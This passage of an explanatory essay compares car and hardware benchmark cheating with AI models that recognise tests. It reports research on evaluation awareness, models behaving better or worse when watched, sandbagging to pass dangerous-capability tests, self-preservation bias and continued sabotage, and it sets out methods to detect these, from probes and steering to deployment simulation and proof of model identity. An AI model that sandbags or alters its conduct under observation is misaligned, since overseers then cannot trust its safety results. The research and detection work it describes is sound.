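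### Two openly reported scores for GPT-6 Astra

A model's score can also change greatly when only the test set-up differs. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The foundation used two harnesses, programs that show a game to the model and carry out its moves.

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes a model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations instead of dropping the beginning.

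ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* published both sets of results side by side, for six settings of how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
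| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column and come from different effort settings. At the same setting, switching the harness changed the score by 36 to 81 points. Astra scored higher with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

These differences are far larger than any that Singh and colleagues measured on LMArena, but they don't make the Provider Adapter a defeat device, because ARC Prize disclosed the change. It named the harness beside each score and explained how the two harnesses differed.

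The higher score may also be closer to ordinary use. OpenAI had made this argument two months earlier about an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When the model's reasoning was kept and its conversations were condensed, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI wrote that it used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool.

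OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but if its description of its products is accurate, the Standard harness understates what its customers get. ARC Prize intended that harness to compare companies under equal conditions and to have each model select what information to keep. A buyer choosing between two companies' models needs scores from the same harness. Someone who already uses ChatGPT may learn more from the Provider Adapter result, as far as puzzle games can predict performance on their own tasks.

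People who repeated the scores didn't always include the disclosure. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that many accounts, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the older model's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7%. The improvement in that harness was still large, at about 55 points, but the popular comparison made it look like 92.

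## AI models that recognise tests without being built to

ARC Prize chose the harnesses for GPT-6 Astra and named them beside the scores. A model that infers from its input that someone is testing it, and then behaves differently, is a harder case. Researchers call the ability to make this inference evaluation awareness, a term that implies nothing about consciousness. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, use "aware" only for what a model's responses suggest, and intend no analogy with human awareness.

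The claim that a model can acquire a defeat device through training has four premises:

1. The model can tell tests from ordinary use.
2. Its behaviour depends on whether it takes the situation for a test.
3. This dependence makes the test result better than the result in ordinary use.
4. Nobody installed it.

Ferrara's definition covers such a device, because it doesn't require intent.

A little algebra shows how the first three premises fit together. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share t of its tests and a share u of its ordinary conversations. Its average result is a when it suspects a test and b when it doesn't. If the work is otherwise the same, the average is ta + (1 − t)b in tests and ua + (1 − u)b in use. Subtracting one from the other gives

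gap = (t − u) × (a − b)

The gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary conversations depends on two factors: how much more often it suspects a test when it is in one, and how much that suspicion changes its behaviour. For example, a model might suspect a test in 60% of tests and 10% of ordinary conversations, and behave well 95% of the time when suspicious and 85% otherwise. It would then behave well 5 percentage points more often in tests (0.5 × 10). If either difference is zero, there is no gap. Most studies measure only one of the two factors.

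### Telling tests from ordinary use

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests. The best model reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.83, which means it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect sorting would give 1.

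AUC measures only how well a model ranks tests above real use, so a model can rate every transcript as a probable test and still score well. Needham and colleagues found that models overestimated how often they were being tested. Overestimating raises u as well as t, which can make the gap smaller, as it did whenever Volkswagen's software mistook an ordinary trip for a test.

In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) object that asking a model "Does this look like a test?" puts the idea into the prompt. They instead examined the activations of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which are long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations separately for contrasting texts about testing and ordinary use, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and a probe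 scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

Their best probe reached an AUC of 0.829. The one they used for most of the work reached 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. The researchers had picked each probe from the model's 80 layers by its score on the same dataset, which probably inflates these figures. The probe classified 100%, 94%, 81% and 37% of the prompts as test-like in four sets designed to test for deception.

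Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar signal in six open models, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of each. Their tests and ordinary conversations also differed in topic, style and length. They built the probe from pairs of prompts matched in all three, so they are less likely to have measured format alone. A probe built this way can still react to format in other prompts, as Nguyen and colleagues saw when real users asked mathematics questions that resembled a benchmark.

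This is a good objection to calling the signal awareness, but a weaker one to the comparison with defeat devices, because Volkswagen's software also worked without any concept of a regulator. A model can use tidy formatting to distinguish tests from real use if such formatting is more common in tests.

### Evaluations of Claude and Muse Spark in 2026

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of them write in this reasoning that they seem to be in a test. Apollo Research (2026) calls this "verbalized" evaluation awareness and lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark among the models that have shown it.

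Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness that Apollo had observed. It often identified scenarios as "alignment tests", named Apollo, and reasoned that it should behave well because it was in a safety evaluation. Meta then searched the model's reasoning for signs of this awareness in tests it ran itself, and published the results in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* in April 2026. On average, the model expressed some suspicion that it was being tested in 10.9% of runs, and explicitly recognised the test in 3.9%. It expressed suspicion in an average of 17.6% of runs on public benchmarks, but 1.0% on internal tests that nobody had discussed publicly. Meta suggests that the model may have read about the public benchmarks during training, or that the internal tests may have looked more realistic.

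A high rate of suspicion doesn't show that a model is good at telling tests from real use. Meta also reports that Muse Spark had a limited ability to distinguish the two, so some of its suspicion may have been indiscriminate.

A low rate is also hard to interpret, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). When testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%, but spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

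Heidari and colleagues compared the spoken and internal signals prompt by prompt. The correlation did not exceed 0.19 in any of the six models, and in four of them the probe did no better than a random direction.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a search for cases where the model recognised a test without saying so, using a tool that translates activations into short descriptions. Anthropic first removed transcripts in which the scenario mentioned evaluation or monitoring. Of the model's remaining turns in automated safety tests, 7.6% showed evaluation awareness, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In one scenario, the model refused to help buy weapons-grade uranium and discussed only the danger of nuclear proliferation, while the tool described the exchange as a safety evaluation. Anthropic's probe agreed only weakly with this tool, so the percentages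 depend a good deal on the method.

Anthropic also provides a rare measurement of recognition in ordinary use. The tool found evaluation awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns of internal programming work, or roughly 0.3%. The difference between tests and use, t − u, is about 7.3 percentage points. Even if recognition turned certain misbehaviour into perfect conduct, the average turn would score only 7.3 points better in tests than in use, or about 17 if all the ambiguous turns counted. These figures are rough, because one moment of recognition could affect a whole conversation, and programming is a poor match for high-stakes safety scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms could be more common in high-stakes real use.

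### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model whose output includes "this is a test" may still behave as it would have otherwise. Meta checked this by comparing runs of the same test with and without suspicion in Muse Spark's output. The difference was statistically significant in three tests, and in all three the runs with suspicion had better results. The table shows these tests and DeceptionBench, where suspicion was most common. The last column multiplies the share of runs with suspicion by the difference in results, which assumes that suspicion caused the whole difference.

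| Test | What it measures | Runs with suspicion | Result with suspicion | Result without | Effect on the overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench | Declining to answer questions that have no known answer | 8.5% | 82% | 57% | +2.2 points |
| CharXiv Missing Images | Inventing the contents of a missing image | 7.0% | 14% | 32% | −1.3 points |
| IHEval | Following the right instruction when several conflict | 6.8% | 87% | 82% | +0.3 points |
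| DeceptionBench | Deceiving | 35.8% | 1% | 2% | −0.4 points (not significant) |

The effects on the overall results are small because suspicion was uncommon or, on DeceptionBench, made little difference. They would be larger if the model also acted on suspicions it didn't express. But suspicion may not have caused the differences. An obvious trick question is easier both to recognise as a test and to answer correctly, and Meta warns against assuming that suspicion was the cause.

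Researchers can get better evidence about causes by steering the model, which means strengthening or suppressing the internal signal while the model works. Anthropic did this with an early version of Mythos Preview, suppressing three directions in the model's internal activity, related to recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. As a control, it also suppressed directions with irrelevant meanings, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

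Suppressing any of the three relevant directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Helping people with misuse increased the most, while deception rose only slightly. Even then, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without steering. The controls make it unlikely that steering alone caused the increase. But a request for weapons-grade uranium is suspicious whether or not it is a test, so suppressing the test signal may also have weakened the model's suspicion of the person asking, which could explain the increase.

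*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B to be more aware of evaluation reduced its rate of self-preservation bias from 56.7% to 39.9%, while steering it to be less aware left the rate nearly unchanged. Only 0.8% of the model's answers contained words suggesting awareness to begin with, so suppressing awareness could hardly have had much effect. Strengthening awareness raised that share only to 5.2%. Since the bias fell by far more than this share rose, the model either recognised tests without saying so or responded to some other effect of the steering.

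Abdelnabi and Salem steered three open models to be less or more aware that they might be being tested. One of them, QwQ-32B, normally mentioned a possible test in its reasoning in 17.7% of responses. Suppressing awareness cut this to 0.8%, and strengthening it raised the figure to 57.9%. The effect on the models' behaviour depended on the task. The researchers saw no significant change in compliance with harmful requests from their own collection or from the standard HarmBench set. On harmful tasks with realistic details, suppression doubled the rate at which another model, Qwen3-32B, carried them out. But when the details were obviously fictional, strengthening awareness made the models more likely to carry out harmful tasks.

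Other results are just as mixed. According to the review by Donnelly and colleagues, one team found that adding or removing evaluation-aware reasoning changed how often models took covert actions, while another found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. The evidence is good enough to say that recognition can change behaviour in some models and tasks, but not to give a general rule about how much.

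### Which way the results move

If a model behaves better when it is observed, its safety results look better than they should, as may have happened with Mythos Preview and Muse Spark. The fictional tasks of Abdelnabi and Salem show the opposite effect. A model that complies with a harmful request because it concludes that nothing is at stake looks more dangerous in the test than it is in use. Its behaviour changes under test, as it would with a defeat device, but a defeat device makes a product look better rather than worse. Recognising a test also doesn't guarantee good conduct. In UK AISI's tests, Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6.

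Sandbagging lowers a model's score, and whether this helps the model depends on the purpose of the test. In mathematics, a deliberately poor result makes the model look worse, much as slowing down for FurMark lowered the results of graphics cards. In a test for dangerous abilities, such as knowledge of biological weapons, a low score is reassuring and may help the model get approved for release.

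In its 2024 mathematics tests, Apollo Research gave the models their reason to sandbag by telling them what a high score would lead to. *Scheming research*, a page that summarises Apollo's evaluations, also reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini sandbagged in April 2025 when doing so helped further their goals. That September, Apollo found sandbagging and strong evaluation awareness in a pre-release version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In March 2026, it found little sandbagging in GPT-5.4.

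Meta didn't find enough evidence that Muse Spark sandbagged spontaneously in its internal tests of dangerous abilities, where the model almost never mentioned being tested. Meta adds that a sophisticated enough model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone can't rule this out. There is therefore much stronger evidence that models can sandbag than that they do so habitually.

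In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Heidari and colleagues describe what appears to be the same case, in which an outside evaluator considered its own results unreliable because the model so often mentioned being tested. An evaluator in this position doesn't know how much the model's behaviour in tests differs from its behaviour in ordinary use, or in which direction.

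### Where the recognition comes from

Olmo 3's developers publish versions of the models from several stages of training, so researchers can track evaluation awareness as it develops. Heidari and colleagues found the internal signal already in the base model, which has learned only to predict text. It became clearer after fine-tuning on example conversations and then stayed about the same. Some hint of awareness appeared in 0.9% of the larger model's answers at the base stage and 6.1% at the end of training.

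A 2025 study by Apollo and OpenAI found a steeper rise. Over one OpenAI training run, evaluation awareness in the model's reasoning increased from 2% to 20.6%. As with the Claude models, part of the rise could come from the model mentioning tests more often rather than recognising them more often.

Reinforcement learning could make a model behave better in tests than in ordinary use, even if nobody intends this or rewards bad behaviour in ordinary use. Developers grade the model's answers and reward the good ones. The tasks often look like tests, with tidy questions and checkable answers, so the improvements may carry over only partly to messier conversations. Apollo reported in July 2026 that reinforcement learning for production models makes them more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards. Anthropic also noticed rare training episodes in which Mythos Preview's activations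 represented a grader that its text never mentioned, but didn't test whether this affected the output.

Some experiments supplied the cue themselves. Abdelnabi and Salem put made-up web addresses containing words such as "mocktest" into their prompts. A model that concludes from such an address that it is being tested has understood the prompt, which is little evidence that it would recognise a realistic test. The cue can't explain every case, though, because 43% of the passages in which QwQ-32B showed awareness came from the versions with plausible addresses. Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview are less open to this objection, because Anthropic had removed the scenarios that mentioned testing.

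The phrase "nobody installed it" is also hard to interpret when a company chose all the training data and rewards. Developers can install test recognition on purpose. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without discussing this in its reasoning. After they told the model that it was one of those trained to do this, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and in 14.8% of its answers to real users' prompts. Someone with only the finished weights would have trouble telling whether a developer had trained such a habit deliberately. The training records would be better evidence.

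Of these models, Claude Mythos Preview comes closest to fitting the whole argument. It recognised tests more often than it mistook ordinary work for tests, and it behaved somewhat worse when Anthropic used steering to suppress that recognition. But Anthropic did the steering on an earlier version of the model, the ordinary work was all programming, and nobody directly measured the gap between the model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use.

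### How this differs from Volkswagen's software

People at Volkswagen requested and approved the test-recognition software. No evidence has emerged that anyone did the same for evaluation awareness in Claude or Muse Spark. The English court inferred a device's purpose from how it worked, but it too was judging something that engineers had designed. A developer that measures a gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in use, and releases the model anyway, would be easier to blame, though for releasing it rather than for building a defeat device.

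Contag and colleagues could also find the stored test curves in Volkswagen's code. Nobody can read a language model's weights in this way. Donnelly and colleagues tested whether current tools could detect unspoken recognition from the activations of their specially trained model. They tried probes and two newer methods, and the best version of each reached a median AUC of only 0.63 to 0.72 across four sets of prompts. On one set, all three were close to guessing. The test was fairly easy because the model relied on conspicuous cues.

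The Volkswagen software could recognise only trips that fitted its stored profiles. Mythos Preview's activations suggested that it was treating situations as different as the uranium purchase, a conversation about consciousness and a bank customer who hinted at suicide as tests, though no one had to prepare it for each one. But Muse Spark's recognition may be partly tied to particular tests, since it was much more likely to suspect a test in public benchmarks than in Meta's unpublished ones.

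## Which methods of exposure and which sanctions carry over to AI

Muse Spark was less likely to identify unfamiliar tests as tests. Testers of graphics cards and phones had exploited the same weakness by changing any part of a test that a product might recognise. Other investigators departed from the standard test procedure, measured products in ordinary use or read the software itself. All four methods have counterparts for language models, but some of the conditions that made them work are missing.

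### Rewriting the test, with a control

An altered-test check gives a false alarm if the alteration makes the work harder. Futuremark therefore ran its altered 3DMark03 on a rival's card as well. The Nvidia card's score fell by 19.4% and that of the control product, an ATI card, by 1.9%. Even if harder work caused all of ATI's fall, it would explain only about 1.9 points of Nvidia's:

unexplained fall = 19.4 − 1.9 = 17.5 percentage points

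ATI's card was a flawed control, because nearly all of the fall in its score came from a test that its own driver recognised. The alteration itself therefore probably lowered scores very little, and the true figure for Nvidia's inflation is closer to 19.4 points. Subtracting the control's fall understates the inflation when the control's score is inflated too. If ATI's driver had inflated its score as much as Nvidia's did, both scores would have fallen by 19.4% and the difference would have been zero.

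For language models, testers reword a benchmark's questions or write new ones of the same kind. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites GSM1k, a faithful 2024 re-creation of a school mathematics benchmark, on which accuracy dropped by up to 8%. More recent results are harder to interpret.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to reword questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU without changing the knowledge they required. The accuracy of the smaller GPT-4o-mini fell from 52.9% to 46.9%, which looks like memorisation, but GPT-4o's own accuracy rose from 58.8% to 67.7%. GPT-4o is a poor control, because it wrote the new questions and may have phrased them in a way that suited it, so the 14.9-point difference between the two changes is not a reliable measure of memorisation. When GPT-4o instead replaced key names with indirect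 descriptions, its accuracy rose by only 0.6 points and the smaller model's fell by 3.9.

Models are also sensitive to wording for reasons unrelated to memory. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models often fail on a benchmark's original wording and succeed on a paraphrase, and that the reverse is also common. A tester should therefore count changes in both directions. If a model loses 12 correct answers out of 100 and gains 9 after rewording, only the net loss of 3 could point to memorisation, and even that could be chance.

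*SPENCE* (2026) looks for a more specific pattern. It tested models on questions to translate into database queries, and on paraphrases of each question ranked by how much their sentence structure differed from the original. Accuracy fell considerably as the difference grew, as expected if the models had memorised the originals. But the paraphrases that differ most may also be the most awkward to read, so the paper calls the pattern only a possible sign of contamination.

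Small samples are another problem. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models misuse stored memories about a user, includes a rewording check on 50 samples. In one category, the failure rate of Claude 4.5 Sonnet went from 36% to 34%, or one sample, and that of Gemini 3 Pro went from 68% to 76%, or four samples. Fifty samples are enough to rule out a collapse like the one in Nvidia's pixel shader test, but not a gap of a few points.

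The best control for contamination would be a model whose training ended before the benchmark came out, because it cannot have memorised the questions. But such a model is usually older and weaker, so rewording the questions may affect it differently.

Testers can also hide one of a question's answer options and ask the model to supply it. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed the missing option much less often in newly generated questions than in existing benchmarks. The new questions serve as a control. The models still guessed some of the missing options in them, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so only the additional correct guesses on existing benchmarks suggest memorisation.

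New questions don't stay new for long once published. *Autonomous Research Agents* adds that a model with web access can look up the answers during the test, even if its training data never contained them. Blocking web access prevents this, but then the test no longer matches how people use the model.

### Ferrara's protocol

New questions in the old format won't expose a model that recognises the format. Ferrara proposes a protocol called Trigger-Axis-Aware Differential Probing, which keeps the task fixed and varies five kinds of cue separately:

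- the form of the prompt, such as a multiple-choice layout;
- information outside the user's text, such as the interface or the system prompt;
- who seems to be talking to the model, such as a researcher or a customer;
- how closely the inputs as a whole resemble a benchmark rather than ordinary use;
- signs that someone is monitoring or assessing the model.

The tester gets five numbers, one for each kind of cue. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in a test. It still refuses 94% or 95% after four of the changes, but only 80% when the tester removes the signs of monitoring. This suggests that the model reacts to those signs, and anyone with access to the public interface can look for such a drop.

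The protocol resembles ICCT's procedure for cars, which also changes one variable at a time. ICCT tried its procedure on real cars, but Ferrara reports no validation and presents the protocol as a research agenda. Ferrara also acknowledges that the protocol would miss a device that reacts to a cue outside the five kinds it covers.

Changing one cue at a time can also miss test detection that relies on several cues. Volkswagen's software stopped treating a trip as a test only when the trip departed from every stored profile, so a tester who changed the official cycle just enough to depart from one might have seen no effect. Similarly, a model that behaves as if it is being tested whenever any of several cues is present will keep doing so when a tester removes only one. Testing every combination of five cues avoids this problem but takes 32 runs of the benchmark instead of six.

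A large change isn't always suspicious either. A model may reasonably answer a doctor and a teenager differently, so the tester has to decide whether the task is still the same.

### When two results count as the same behaviour

Computer scientists who study emission software have tried to define this precisely. Hermanns, Biewer and colleagues (2018), in *Verification, Testing, and Runtime Monitoring of Automotive Exhaust Emissions*, use a property called robust cleanness. The manufacturer and the user first agree on a set of standard inputs, such as an official test cycle, and on two limits. One limit, κ_in, says how far an input may differ from the standard and still count as similar. The other, κ_out, says how far the output may then differ. The software is robustly clean if

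input difference ≤ κ_in at every moment so far ⇒ output difference ≤ κ_out

Hermanns and colleagues tried this on a diesel Nissan van. They drove the old European test cycle on a dynamometer, then repeated it with the target speed raised and lowered in a wave by up to 5 km/h about every 13 seconds. They allowed a speed difference of 15 km/h and a NOx difference of 180 milligrams per kilometre. The speed stayed within its limit, but the van emitted 3.24 times as much NOx, an increase of 404 milligrams per kilometre. They took this as an indication of manipulated software.

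A diesel without a defeat device would probably also emit more NOx if it kept speeding up and slowing down. Testing one as a control on the same altered cycle would have shown how much of the increase was normal.

The distance between sentence structures in *SPENCE* could serve as the input difference for a language model. The output difference is harder to define, because two answers can share hardly any words and both be right, or differ by one digit and disagree. A strict limit would also wrongly flag many models that have no defeat device, because harmless rewording changes their answers.

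A product can also satisfy the definition and still cheat, because the definition covers only inputs close to the standard. A device that stayed in test mode until the speed differed from the official cycle by 20 km/h would have passed the test Hermanns and colleagues used on the van. Volkswagen's tighter profiles would have failed it. The researchers calculate that a Volkswagen Sharan driven 5 km/h slower than the official cycle would have left test mode in under three minutes.

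### Leaving the scripted path

The free camera exposed Nvidia's clipping planes because Futuremark had built the landscape beyond the scripted path and knew what it should look like.

With a language model, a tester can ask an unplanned follow-up question or change a number halfway through a problem, which makes a memorised answer much less useful. This works well for mathematics, where the tester can work out the new answer, but less well for open-ended tasks, where nobody has a correct answer to compare against.

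AI agents, which use tools over many steps, are also difficult to test because they may leave the expected path and open a file or contact a service that the tester never prepared. Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, has another model improvise the file contents and service replies. If these are implausible, the agent may detect that the files or services are not real.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a security incident at UK AISI in July 2026, explains that an agent that thinks its surroundings are simulated may take risks it would avoid in real life. If it also realises that the test is about its conduct, it may behave better than usual. These effects can partly cancel, so an ordinary-looking result doesn't prove that the agent believed the scenario.

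The investigators searched the models' reasoning for statements that the services were real and statements that they were simulated. Both kinds often appeared in different parts of the same transcript. Statements that the services were real were more common for every model except GPT-6 Astra.

### Measuring in ordinary use

The West Virginia team found Volkswagen's excess emissions by driving the cars on the road, without knowing anything about the software. The closest equivalent for a language model uses real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this before it releases a model:

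1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an earlier model, and remove information that identifies the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Count how often these replies contain each known kind of misbehaviour, and look for new kinds.
5. After the release, count again in the new model's real conversations and compare.

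The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from ordinary use. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

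For replies to real conversations, this rate and two other measures of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in ordinary use. Recognition was therefore at most about 14%, which is 8.6 points above ordinary use, compared with at least 93.5 points above it for the traditional tests. An 8.6-point difference is too small for suspicion to cause a large gap between the model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use, so a tester doesn't have to find out whether the model acts on what it recognises.

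Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour over several releases. When the frequency of one changed by a factor of at least 1.5, their method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the kinds where they could compare the two methods, theirs was right 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's older method, which reuses prompts that had caused problems before. For GPT-5.4, however, their forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor.

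The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real set-ups. The method would still have revealed the behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared.

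Agents are harder to test this way because they change files and contact outside services. OpenAI's researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. A judge asked to pick the real transcript from a pair chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original conversation, the matching program code, past tool responses and read-only network access, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

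Any method based on sampling can miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Testers still need scenarios designed to provoke such failures, but models can more easily recognise these as tests. OpenAI has built such tests from incidents with a long-running model it had used internally, and reports that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

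Outsiders are at a greater disadvantage with AI models than they were with cars, because they can't get access to a developer's private conversations. The West Virginia team could rent a Volkswagen to test. Hermanns and colleagues later built a monitor that reads a car's own NOx sensor for about $100, compared with about $250,000 for professional portable equipment. With it they found that an Audi A7 emitted 68 milligrams of NOx per kilometre with a full urea tank and 187 with a nearly empty one.

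Public data is a partial substitute. When OpenAI's researchers repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the typical error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. An organisation can also use its own records. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compared its test scenarios with UK AISI staff's real sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

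### Reading the mechanism

Contag and colleagues needed only Volkswagen's finished firmware and a way to search it for stored test curves. The equivalent for a language model is probing its activations.

Nguyen and colleagues' main probe reached an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Their control probe, built only from the difference between "yes" and "no" answers with no mention of testing, reached 0.682. The control therefore had 58% of the main probe's margin over guessing (0.182 of 0.316). The remaining margin is meaningful, but much less impressive than an AUC of 0.816 suggests.

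A probe also shows only that a model represents something related to testing. The curves in the firmware likewise showed only a link to testing until Contag and colleagues traced their effect on exhaust recirculation. The equivalent step for a model is steering, which can change more than the tester intends. Ferrara considers this kind of internal analysis the only approach that could show what a model detects, but also the least mature for large models.

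Outsiders could obtain Volkswagen's firmware and can download the weights of an open model, but they depend on the developer's own analysis of a closed model like Claude Mythos Preview.

### Proving that the tested model is the released one

Even a perfect test of a model is of little use to people who are given a different one. The West Virginia team avoided this problem by getting its cars from sources other than the manufacturers. Many people use AI models through a company's servers, where the company can change the model behind a familiar name from one week to the next.

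In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, and withdrew it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not tell whether their results still applied. A provider can also change the system prompt, safety filters or hardware without renaming the model.

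OpenAI attaches a "system fingerprint" to answers from its API, which should help users notice when the configuration behind a model name changes. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these fingerprints for six model names over two months. None of the names referred to a stable enough configuration, even those with a date that supposedly fixed the version.

A hash, a short code calculated from a file, is more reliable because any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. If LMArena had published a hash of the Maverick weights it tested, anyone who downloaded the released model could have seen at once that its weights were different. But a hash of the weights doesn't cover the system prompt, and it changes even if an edit to the weights makes no practical difference.

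Users can't calculate the hash themselves if the model stays on the provider's servers. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a way round this, using the example of an insurance company. The company publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the certified model without revealing it, and then supplies with each answer a mathematical proof that this model produced it. But in the paper's workflow, the company sees the audit data before it commits to a model, so it could first tune the model to the audit.

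Another solution is secure hardware, which runs a program in an isolated part of a processor and signs a record of what ran. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), this record ties the hash of a model to the audit program, the audit data and the result. When people later use the model, the hardware checks its hash against the record and stops if they don't match.

It is also useful to tie in the audit program, because a maker can falsify the test instead of the product. Hermanns and colleagues list Nissan, Mitsubishi, Mazda and Suzuki among the carmakers that cheated while running emissions tests, without a defeat device. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that a way to prove the same model was trained, tested and released was one to four years away, and said it was uncertain whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough.

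Without the provider's help, users can only study the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several ways of doing this. Earlier research had found one classifier about 98% accurate at telling different models apart, but it was right only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, when a provider had only compressed the model to save money. Asking the model what it was didn't help either, because it gave only the name of its model family at best.

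Cai and colleagues got better results from log probabilities, which show how likely each piece of text was according to the model. But a user needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and nobody outside the company has one if the model is closed. Many providers also don't release full log probabilities. Secure hardware was the most robust option. The slowdown is a weak reason not to use it, since it reduced the system's text output by less than 3% when handling 64 requests at once.

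A dishonest provider could also build a true defeat device, which would detect benchmark questions, send them to the advertised model and send all other questions to a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that any check with unusual questions is vulnerable to this trick, and presents a statistical test meant to withstand it for models with public weights.

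Requiring proof of identity between the tested and released versions would have exposed Maverick, but Volkswagen would have passed because its cars ran the same software in the laboratory as on the road. The table compares how well each method would work for the three kinds of AI case.

| Method | Memorised benchmark questions | Special version submitted | Model that recognises tests |
|---|---|---|---|
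| Rewriting the questions | Good, with a clean control | No use | Works only if it removes what the model recognises |
| Changing one cue at a time | Limited | Limited | Promising, but without validation |
| Leaving the script | Good where the tester knows the right answer | No use | Limited |
| Measuring in ordinary use | Good if someone can mark the answers | Good | Good, except for rare failures |
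| Reading the mechanism | Limited | Good if the tester has both sets of weights | Finds a signal more easily than its effect |
| Proof of identity | No use | Good | No use |

### Who could impose a penalty

A benchmark's owner controls only that benchmark's rankings. Futuremark and Geekbench's developer could remove a phone from their rankings, but they could not fine its maker or demand internal documents. LMArena was in the same position with Meta, and its response embarrassed the company but carried no direct penalty.

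Buyers can sue for compensation, but they usually have to show how much money the deception cost them. When a phone is a few percent slower than its score suggests, that loss is small. Samsung's $2.8 million settlement over the Galaxy S4 came to less than $8 for each of the 367,000 buyers it covered. A Korean court dismissed the claims over slowed games because the buyers had not proved a loss.

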